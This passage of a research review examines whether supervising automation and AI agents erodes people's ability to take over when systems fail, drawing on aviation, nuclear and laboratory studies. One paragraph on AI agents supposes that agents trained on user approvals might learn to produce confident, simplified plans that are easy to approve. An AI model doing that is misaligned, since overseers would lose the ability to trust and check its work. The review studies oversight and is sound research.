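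A learned system can also change. If it keeps learning in service, or its developers retrain it, the supervisor's understanding can go out of date without any visible sign. Freezing the system between updates limits the problem, but each update may still change how it behaves in situations the supervisor thought were familiar.

A learned system's failures are also harder to anticipate. It may perform badly in conditions that differ from its training data, even if the difference looks trivial to a person. Suppose a landing system trained on images of dry runways misjudges a wet one because of the reflections. All the sensors are working, so no broken part sets off an alarm, and a thousand good landings in dry weather have given the supervisor no reason to expect the error. Endsley wants AI systems to detect when a situation is beyond their capabilities and signal for help, but an AI that monitors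 itself may miss its own errors.

Endsley notes that people making decisions in real time may have no time to read complex explanations, and that a display of what the AI perceives, expects and will do next is more likely to be useful. Bainbridge had already pointed out that for a person to follow a computer's decisions, the computer would have to use methods and a pace that the person could keep up with, even when these were not the most efficient.

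Endsley also wrote in 2023 that AI was "still not that intelligent". AI has become much more capable since then, but the conundrum still applies, because a more capable system gives its supervisor even less to do.

### Does overseeing AI agents weaken the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, usually using a language model. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent can produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can review them. It also stops repeatedly to ask for permission, and users who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also does the work that would have maintained the user's expertise, so the user becomes less able to judge what it does.

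Training could make this worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user's careless approvals count as successes. Later versions of the agent might then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve.

Parts of this case rest on studies of people using AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied the risk that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after exposure to AI, and Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. In a study closer to oversight, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) found that experienced software developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

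These findings do not establish the central claim. The doctors and essay writers were using AI to help with their own tasks rather than supervising an autonomous agent. The developers took shortcuts, but that does not show that oversight made them worse at their job. A direct test would measure how well people caught an agent's errors before and after months of overseeing it, and compare their results with those of people who kept doing the work themselves.

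Other parts of the argument are analogies with older automation. Mitchell and colleagues rely on 1995 research by Endsley and Kiris for the loss of situation awareness. They cite a 2013 study of people supervising several uncrewed vehicles for the claim that people lose the ability to engage with a system that seldom needs them. The training loop is a hypothesis, which they label "potential". Sellen and Horvitz are more cautious in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023). They present their lessons from aviation as extrapolation and write that "we understand very little" about how handing work to AI will affect people's skills.

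The analogy is also limited because a software developer may tire of approving dozens of requests, whereas a Level 3A supervisor may receive no alerts all day. People in both jobs lose practice, but approval fatigue comes from too many demands, so it would matter mainly in Level 3A operations with frequent alerts.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The conundrum also suggests that people may not adapt, because they learn how far to trust a tool by seeing its mistakes, and the supervisor of a system that fails once in 100,000 hours may never see one.

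### The case that a lighter workload helps

The opposing argument is that automation frees attention, letting a supervisor watch more carefully and think further ahead. Bainbridge's own paper cites evidence for this. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control was better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported more planning during aircraft emergencies, presumably because they no longer had to fly at the same time. The pilots reported less planning in abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was handling for them.

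Endsley accepts that drivers using an automated system may sometimes be more aware because they can look around more. At other times they are less aware, so their awareness varies more. People also judge their own awareness poorly. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46 percent believed that the autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little relation between people's self-ratings and objective measures of their awareness.

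The workload argument holds only if the person had too much to do before and now gives the freed attention to the system and its surroundings. In a simulator study described in Gouraud and colleagues' 2017 review, pilots with more automation and nothing to do tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight. The display must also show enough for an attentive person to understand the situation, and the person must have kept the skill to act on it.

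A supervisor watching one Level 3A aircraft in cruise hardly meets the first condition, because there is little workload to relieve. A supervisor of twenty aircraft may well meet it, but the attention freed from one aircraft is then likely to go to the other nineteen. The kind of emergency also matters. Automation gives the pilot time to think when an engine fails and the autopilot still works, but if the automation itself has failed, the supervisor has to take on its work while finding out what went wrong.

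## Laboratory experiments in which the automation fails

If supervising automation makes people less able to take over from it, they should do worse when it fails than people who have been doing the task themselves. To test this, experimenters teach participants a simulated task, such as choosing routes or keeping a plant's pressures within limits, and then have them do it with automation that works correctly for a while and fails without warning. The experimenters measure how long participants take to notice the failure and make their next decision, and how well they then do the task by hand. Many also measure situation awareness, often with SAGAT.

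In most of these experiments, some participants do the whole task by hand while others use automation at one or more levels. Researchers need the manual group as a comparison to show an out-of-the-loop problem.

The automation can fail by stopping, leaving the person to resume the task, or by continuing but making an error, which the person then has to catch. A Level 3A supervisor could face either kind of failure.

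### The expert system that stopped working

Endsley and Kiris published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1995. Their participants, who were students, made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. There were five levels of control:

1. The participant decided alone.
2. The system recommended an option and the participant decided.
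3. The system chose an option and acted if the participant agreed.
4. The system chose an option and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The system decided and acted without the participant.

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, participants who had been relying on an expert system took longer to make decisions when it failed, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They lost awareness mainly at the second level, comprehension. According to Avetisyan and colleagues' summary, people in this position still have the low-level information but understand less of what is changing. Full automation did the most harm, and Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels that left the person some part in the decision.

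They concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, and the results support this. If participants had stopped paying attention, they should also have missed basic information, but their perception did not decline. Complacency usually arises when people have competing work, and these participants had only navigation to do. Skill decay is too slow to explain a loss within one experiment.

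The conclusion is an inference, because nobody measured passive processing directly. Participants in the manual condition had also just been making the same kind of decision, so some of their advantage may have come from recent practice. A Level 3A supervisor would have the same disadvantage under either explanation.

### Failures that people miss

The expert system's failure was obvious to its users, but in a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people had to detect the automation's failures themselves. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

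The routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with varying reliability. In a second experiment, in which monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

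Variation in reliability apparently kept people checking, because they had reason to think it might have changed. Operators of a certified Level 3A system would have no such reason, since its makers would aim for high, steady reliability. Complacency appeared only when people had other work to do, which suggests that a supervisor of twenty aircraft is at greater risk than a supervisor of one. People who only had to monitor performed well, but their sessions lasted half an hour, so the result does not show that someone could keep this up through a four-hour flight. The 20-minute figure is also specific to this task and to automation that failed often, so it is not a general limit on how long people can safely supervise a machine.

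### Ten levels of control and a mixed result

Endsley and Kaber's later experiment suggests that a designer cannot predict the harm from the degree of automation alone, because awareness and recovery did not always fall as automation rose. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points when one reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so they needed a strategy. The experiment covered all ten levels of Kaber and Endsley's scale, from manual control to full automation.

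In the trials with failures, the computer handed the task back to participants three times in ten minutes, for one minute each time. Kaber and Endsley report that participants took longest to recover, and dealt with the fewest boxes afterwards, at two levels of automation that let them queue targets for the computer to process. These were level 3 ("batch processing"), near the bottom of the scale, and level 8 ("automated decision making"), near the top. The researchers attribute this to participants concentrating on future targets and paying too little attention to what was happening at the moment of failure.

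The results for awareness were the opposite of those of Endsley and Kiris. Participants understood the state of the task better at the levels where the computer chose the targets or shared in the choice, including full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the reduced workload in a crowded task, where people who did not have to choose targets had more time to look.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that, during normal operation, people gained most from automation that carried out the actions for them. When the automation failed, however, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. A supervisor may therefore understand the situation well and still be slow to resume the task, because recovery requires more than understanding.

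For Level 3A, the awareness result is more encouraging for an operator busy with a large fleet of drones than for the supervisor of one cargo aircraft in cruise. Participants also had little time to become bored in the ten-minute trials, so their good awareness under full automation might not last.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

Single experiments with a few dozen students often contradict one another. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested what they called the **lumberjack effect**, after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". The hypothesis was that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails.

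They first ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, giving manual control rank 0. The four-stage scheme can rank every pair of systems within each of the 18 experiments.

They then ranked the results, giving two systems different ranks only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. They used ranks because few of the original papers had reported how large their effects were.

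They compared the two rankings using **Kendall's tau**, which measures how far two rankings agree. Each pair of systems in an experiment agrees if the more automated system had the better result and disagrees if it had the worse one. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from +1, when every pair agrees, to −1, when every pair disagrees. A value near zero means the rankings have no consistent relation.

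When some results tie, the divisor becomes the square root of the product of the total number of pairs and the number of untied pairs. For example, five levels of automation make ten pairs. If the more automated level did worse in seven pairs and the other three tied, tau would be −7/√(10 × 7), or −.837. The meta-analysis gives this value for Endsley and Kiris, both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness.

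| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau | Lowest and highest tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | −.816 to 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | −1 to .333 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | −1 to .597 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | −1 to .913 |

As automation increased, routine performance usually improved, but situation awareness and performance after a return to manual control tended to get worse. Workload tended to fall, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. In all but one of the experiments that measured both kinds of performance, the correlation (tau) between the degree of automation and performance was lower for return to manual control than for routine work. The exception was an experiment with air traffic controllers, which found no relation between automation and either kind of performance. Researchers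 still dispute whether the trade-off holds for professionals.

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it worsens return-to-manual performance and situation awareness. Of the nine experiments that measured return-to-manual performance, five found that it worsened with more automation. Three, including Endsley and Kaber's, found little or no relation, and one found an improvement. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The probability of so large an average effect arising by chance was .031 for return-to-manual performance and .049 for situation awareness. A test that allowed for an effect in either direction would roughly double these to .06 and .10, above the usual threshold of .05. The probability for routine performance would be well below .05 on either test.

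Tau also does not measure the size of a loss. An experiment in which every increase in automation added half a second to recovery would score −1, and so would one in which every increase added a minute. The averages give each experiment equal weight regardless of its size, and a small experiment that missed a real difference would count as a tie. The meta-analysis therefore supports a claim about the direction of the effect, but a regulator could not use it to estimate how many extra seconds a Level 3A supervisor would need.

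### The boundary at choosing an action

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for where the trade-off becomes severe. Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also helped choose or carry out an action. In these six, tau averaged .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, a far sharper trade-off than in the full set. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine takes over some or all of the choice of action.

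Their explanation draws on the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read. On this account, someone who chooses the actions builds an understanding of the situation while doing so and can use it when the automation fails. This is close to the theory of passive processing.

However, the figure of −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure return-to-manual performance. Both were by the same three researchers in Berlin, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. In one of them, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and the student had to identify the fault, send the right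 repair order and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair.

One group of students worked without help, and the others had one of three aids. The first aid diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the actions to take. The third diagnosed the fault, planned the response and carried it out if the student confirmed. All three aids improved performance while they worked, but when the students had to manage without them, those who had used the third aid had problems. The problems therefore appeared at the level where the machine carries out the response, one step later than the boundary in the meta-analysis. This fits Endsley and Kaber's finding that people recover worse after automation has been carrying out the actions for them.

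Level 3A on EASA's scale is beyond the boundary, wherever exactly it falls, because the system both chooses the actions and carries them out. But Level 1B software that recommends a manoeuvre is also beyond it, as are Level 2B systems, which decide and act too. The six experiments therefore provide little evidence about how active monitoring at Level 2B differs from waiting for an alert at Level 3A.

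The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the advice, favoured by Endsley and Kiris, to choose a medium degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree below which the benefits came without drawbacks. Where a return to manual control is a serious concern, they recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. Designers have since tried several ways to do this. Level 3A rules out most such involvement by definition, because the machine has full authority.

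An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), described by Manzey and colleagues, had a more hopeful result. It compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. When the aid failed completely, participants who had been using the second kind did better, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The two groups had worked under different time pressure, and practice had strong effects, so the type of aid may not fully explain the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that how people use the time automation saves them may matter as much as the degree of automation.

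### Following a wrong diagnosis

The life-support task also tested whether people notice when an aid is wrong. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The experimenters could therefore compare the readings each student checked with the two to four that were enough to verify most diagnoses.

In two earlier studies with the same kind of task, 21 percent of participants in one and 75 percent in the other accepted a false diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked the readings they needed. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more inclined to rely on it without checking. Manzey and colleagues found this over-reliance with all three of their aids, whatever the degree of automation. In their second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

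Some participants looked at the readings that contradicted the aid and still followed the aid. Manzey and colleagues distinguish those who noticed the contradiction but discounted it from those who looked at the readings without taking them in. Neither error would show up in a log of what a supervisor had opened on the screen.

For Level 3A, this matters most if the alert comes with an explanation. A correct diagnosis would save the supervisor much of the time needed to understand the problem, but a false one could lead to the wrong override or to none. A supervisor with seconds to act would have little chance to check it. The over-reliance appeared even with the aid that only diagnosed faults, so leaving the choice of action to the supervisor would not remove the risk.

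### Long waits and long sessions

The 2026 experiment by Ficarella and colleagues separated the effects of a long wait from those of a long session, and it also gives an idea of how large these effects are. Participants watched an aircraft's altitude, speed, heading and flap position, which all fluctuated slightly. When the autopilot made a significant change, they compared its direction with that of the previous change. The autopilot was right if both were increases or both were decreases; otherwise it had made an error.

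Participants responded slightly more slowly after longer waits, but no less accurately. In the researchers' model, responses took about a quarter of a second longer after a wait of 92 seconds than after a wait of 8 seconds. Participants gave no answer to about one in ten changes and judged about 90 percent of the rest correctly. Their responses did not slow down during the session and may have become slightly faster, perhaps because they grew used to the task or because a break halfway through restored some of their vigilance.

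Eye movements differed more clearly. After long waits, participants shifted their gaze less often and held it longer in one place. Late in the session, they blinked more often and for longer, and each gaze became shorter. Their eyelids also appeared to droop, but that result became uncertain when the researchers allowed for differences between individuals. The long gazes are consistent with drifting attention and the blinking with increasing sleepiness.

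An operator could not yet rely on these signs to decide whether a supervisor was ready to take over. A computer model using eye movements from the six seconds before each change could predict whether the response would be fast or slow with at most 56 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. None of the 12 participants was a pilot, and the researchers call for the experiment to be repeated in cockpit simulators.

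### How far the results carry over to Level 3A

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but they had little data for detecting a difference, because only one of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance used professionals. Novices have no long experience to fall back on when the automation fails, so these results may exaggerate the harm to a trained supervisor. But novices also have no long-held skill to lose, so experiments that last an afternoon cannot show how years without practice would affect a trained supervisor.

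The automation also failed far more often than any aircraft system could in service. In Endsley and Kaber's trials, a failure came on average about every three minutes, and participants spent 30 percent of the time in manual control, so they had good reason to stay ready. After the first failure, they also knew what a failure looked like, which a Level 3A supervisor might not. The experiments probably understate the problem in this respect.

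The sessions were also short, so researchers cannot safely extrapolate the quarter-second slowing in the eye-movement study to a wait of several hours. The slowing might level off, or it might become much worse once the supervisor turns to something else.

The laboratory tasks were also simpler than an emergency in flight. When the computer in Endsley and Kaber's experiment returned control of the boxes, participants knew that they had to take over and how to do it. The supervisor of the descending cargo aircraft must first decide whether its computer is behaving correctly, and taking over could be the wrong choice. A measure of how quickly people resume a task leaves out the time needed for that decision and the harm that a mistaken override could do.

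## Studies of pilots, controllers and plant operators

Trained professionals might not show the losses seen in laboratory volunteers, because they know their systems well, practise emergencies and usually work in crews. Few experiments have tested professionals, and the most disputed one took place in a simulated nuclear control room.

### More automation without a loss

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology published that experiment in 2019, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed reactor operators tested the plant's pressure relief system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. They carried out the test procedures by hand or with one of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. During a test, a valve would fail to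 close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

With more automation, crews handled the failure about as well as they did with less, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect, in which more automation helps until it fails and then makes the failure worse, offers very little guidance for designing complex systems.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, had already presented what appears to be the same experiment, from 2002, along with three others. In a French simulator, also in 2002, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. Automation made no measurable difference to their handling of failures, their awareness or their workload. However, most of them were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone.

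In a 2009 experiment closer to Level 3A, automation took a reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched their data for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop, and experts examined 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the losses they had expected were absent. But the experiment was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty, so it could easily have missed a modest loss.

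In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also reviewed the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis and identified the four whose participants were not students. Most of the correlations in these four were zero, though a small experiment that missed a real difference would also show a correlation of zero.

### The dispute over what failed

Several researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns people whose automation stops or misleads them. A working aid could well help a crew manage a broken valve, and a more automated aid could help more.

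This objection seems right. The nuclear result is relevant and fairly reassuring for a Level 3A supervisor if an engine fails and the AI keeps flying correctly, but it offers little guidance if the AI has misjudged the aircraft's height.

The awareness measure is also in dispute. Operators had to say how important various plant readings were in a given situation. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. With SAGAT, operators would have had to report the position. In their talk, Jamieson and Skraaning defended the measure because it responded to changes in the scenario and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. That shows that it measures something, but not that it measures knowledge of the system's current state, which a supervisor needs in order to intervene. The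 improvement in awareness was also only just statistically significant (p = .05).

The operators' own ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect. With more automation, they reported more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop, and the increase was clearly statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more weight because the rating questions addressed the disputed effect most directly.

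The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition. If the delay caused by automation varied between crews with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a simple paired comparison of eight crews would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the delay only if it averaged about 35 seconds. A shorter delay could still matter in an emergency. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improves performance in normal work but worsens it during failures.

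In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their conclusion. Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argues that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. The commentaries that followed were mostly about how to classify failures. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, favours allowing several definitions, because the concept becomes harder to apply as people draw the system's boundaries more widely. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose another classification alongside Skraaning and Jamieson's.

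A broader definition would bring experiments closer to real incidents, in which automation often works as designed but in the wrong circumstances. Settling the original disagreement would still require an experiment in which professionals use automation at several levels and the automation goes wrong. However, the nuclear study is evidence against the claim that more automation always reduces professionals' awareness.

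Jamieson and Skraaning argue more strongly against ranking complex systems by degree of automation at all. In their 2018 talk, they described trying to reproduce experts' rankings of six realistic reactor scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They could produce almost any ranking by changing the formula. They also cite a US report on airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. Several airlines dropped the levels because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer in ways that do not fit a single scale. EASA's levels avoid part of this difficulty because they rank only authority.

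### When the aid misleads a professional

Jamieson and Skraaning picked out four experiments. Two of them tested what happens when an aid gives professionals wrong information, and both found harm.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) asked 27 pilots to fly 20 simulated approaches each, with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display with instructions for dealing with it. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and those given instructions did worst. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people become more vulnerable once a machine helps choose the action. The meta-analysis recorded only the benefit from this experiment, so the harm does not appear in Jamieson and Skraaning's table either.

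Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it was unreliable, they detected one particular conflict better without it. The meta-analysis scored this experiment as showing no relation between automation and performance. That score does not reflect the poorer detection with the unreliable aid, which is the result most relevant to a supervisor.

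Neither experiment gave a machine full authority, and in both the automation failed more often than a certified system would. But they do show that professional experience is not enough to protect people from a misleading aid.

### What airline pilots watch

An airline pilot supervising an autopilot has to know which mode it is in as well as what the aircraft is doing, because two modes can produce the same height and speed now but very different behaviour a minute later. The autopilot may be climbing to a chosen altitude, holding it, or following a path from the flight computer. It can also change modes without any action by the pilot. Short labels on the main display show which mode is active.

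To study how pilots keep track of these modes, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flying a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight readings, such as height and speed, much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a label without working out what it meant the aircraft would do next.

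Pilots may have good reason to watch height and speed first, since those readings show directly whether the aircraft is in danger. But they may then notice a mode change only when the aircraft does something unexpected. They have the information for the first level of awareness but lack the understanding to predict what comes next. The study did not compare these pilots with pilots flying by hand, so it cannot show how much of the problem came from being out of the loop. Poor displays and gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the modes also contributed.

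In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, a reply to Skraaning and Jamieson, Mumaw (2024) blames the displays. He argues that they should show the crew the automation's current goal, what may prevent it from reaching that goal, whether its data are valid, whether it is near an operating limit and how to intervene. A Level 3A supervisor would need the same information at the moment of an alert. A person in the safeguarded role would also have had less reason than a pilot to follow the modes beforehand.

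### Which flying skills fade

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 airline pilots had retained the skills that automation takes over. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

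Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Inattention may have weakened their skills, but pilots with weaker skills to begin with may also have thought less about the flight. The study tested each pilot at only one stage of their career, so it could not track the loss of skill over time.

Hand control may still depend on practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) summarises a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. An earlier study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked handling to recent flying. These results are compatible with Casner's, because pilots can keep enough skill to fly safely and still fly less precisely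 than colleagues who practise regularly.

A supervisor on the ground who enters commands on a screen has little need for manual control, the skill pilots retain best. The job would depend on knowing where the aircraft is, spotting false information and deciding what to do next, which are close to the mental skills that the pilots in Casner's study had trouble with.

Operators also need to know how much practice people get. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2016 that the aviation regulator had no process to ensure that pilots kept up their manual flying. The regulator also could not easily find out how often they flew by hand. US nuclear operators, by contrast, must practise specified abnormal events every year. If the crews in the disputed valve experiment had trained similarly, that may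 partly explain why automation did them no measurable harm.

### Off-task thoughts and surprise

Casner and Jonathan Schooler (2014) interrupted 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator to ask what they were thinking about while the automation flew. Gouraud and colleagues' review drew on this study.

| Thoughts reported | Lower level of automation | Higher level of automation |
|---|---|---|
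| The task at hand | 50% | 27% |
| The flight more broadly, such as planning ahead | 29% | 56% |

This is good evidence that a lighter workload frees pilots to plan. Roughly a fifth of thoughts had nothing to do with the flight at either level of automation, so the higher level did not seem to make pilots' minds wander more. Their minds wandered more when the flight was going to plan, with unrelated thoughts making up 21 percent of reports, compared with 7 percent when it was not. The share was highest, at 25 percent, when pilots were not interacting with the automation.

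A Level 3A supervisor in cruise would spend most of the time in that last condition. The simulator pilots also had more to do than such a supervisor would, because they were responsible for the whole flight, and they knew researchers were watching them.

In a later study of pilots' routine monitoring, *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler did not find the steady decline in performance typical of laboratory vigilance tasks. The pilots missed things mainly when other tasks interrupted them or their minds wandered. They often saved their daydreaming for moments when it would do little harm, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. Professionals may therefore manage their attention better than volunteers when they can predict when they will need it, but they cannot predict an emergency alert.

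Surprise can also impair how pilots use skills they have practised many times. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three events covered in regular training: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the events were presented as in training, but when the events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots.

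These pilots were flying, so the experiment did not test people who had been out of the loop. Its results still suggest that a scheduled simulator check may overstate how well a supervisor would respond to a real alert after months without one. Regular training gives people more practice at carrying out a response than at recognising which response the situation calls for.

### One pilot at the controls while the other rests

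EASA has funded research on a job that more closely resembles the safeguarded role. Aircraft manufacturers had approached the agency about extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot of a large airliner flies alone in cruise while the other rests. The resting pilot is out of the loop by design and has to return when called. Unlike a lone Level 3A supervisor, the returning pilot has a colleague who can explain what has happened.

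Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The first officer flew alone while the captain waited elsewhere in the building. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill and got worse. In the other, a hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic ten minutes after the captain had left, and a second system began to fail as the captain sat down again.

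In the hydraulic scenario, all nine first officers called the captain within one to three minutes of the first warning. The captain returned about two minutes after the call. The trial rules then required 15 minutes for recovery from sleep, during which the captain could study the displays and hear a briefing but not act or take part in decisions.

Most captains said it was easy to catch up. The A350 had diagnosed the failures itself, and its status pages listed what had failed and what that meant for the landing. On a scale from 4 to 70, captains rated their awareness at a median of 46.9 when they returned, while the first officers who had been there throughout rated theirs at 32.8. Once both were on duty, the scores were nearly equal, at 38.6 and 37.4.

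These scores probably overstate what the returning captains knew. Self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know, and this scale, as usually scored, subtracts the demands of the situation from the total. A captain who is only allowed to watch faces fewer demands than a first officer working through a checklist, so the captain can score higher without knowing more. Some captains said they could see the present situation but had missed what led up to it, including what the first officer had already done.

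The separation also affected decisions. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to rejoin the decision, and four of those crews later changed it. One first officer chose Lisbon without realising that the only open runway direction meant landing with a strong tailwind, and noticed the error while explaining the decision to the captain. Another kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which increased the distance to the British airports while the aircraft displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible.

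Five of the nine captains in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one broke the 15-minute rule by starting to help early, for instance with landing calculations. Pilots called the fixed wait artificial. None of the captains had actually slept, so the results could not show what would happen if a drowsy pilot joined in early.

### Waking up to an engine fire

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a study of sleep inertia, the grogginess that impairs thinking just after waking. Crews arrived at an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. The first officer then slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew.

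Three crews ended their rest early, after 67 minutes, when they learned that the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. Two other crews finished their rest period, and the same fire started 40 minutes later. The table gives average times, measured from the start of the fire.

| Action | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest cut short (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the engine fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
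| Released the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Released the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Cleared the fire warning | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. They differed in how long they took to clear the warning, which Fischer and colleagues do not regard as urgent, and one crew that took 11 minutes accounts for much of that difference. The researchers ran no statistical tests because there were so few crews.

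The averages don't show how differently the returning pilots coped. One of the three who were woken early judged himself unfit to act, and the captain did both jobs. The crew still put out the fire, so losing one pilot barely affects a measure of crew speed. If that pilot had been the only supervisor of a Level 3A aircraft, nobody would have responded to the alert.

Crews whose rest was cut short also said they took longer to work together again, partly because one pilot had been out of the loop. One captain slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up.

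Four of the five pilots who flew alone reported high fatigue while doing so, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They had started the day short of sleep and could not use coffee or food to stay alert, as they normally would. Even so, they were busier than a supervisor on the ground watching for an alert would be.

Both studies were small. Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but recruited only five in ten months. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, warn against making up for the missing data with data from today's long-haul flights, which carry extra pilots. They argue that such data cannot predict how monotony would affect a pilot flying alone, or how sleep inertia would affect the pilot who is resting.

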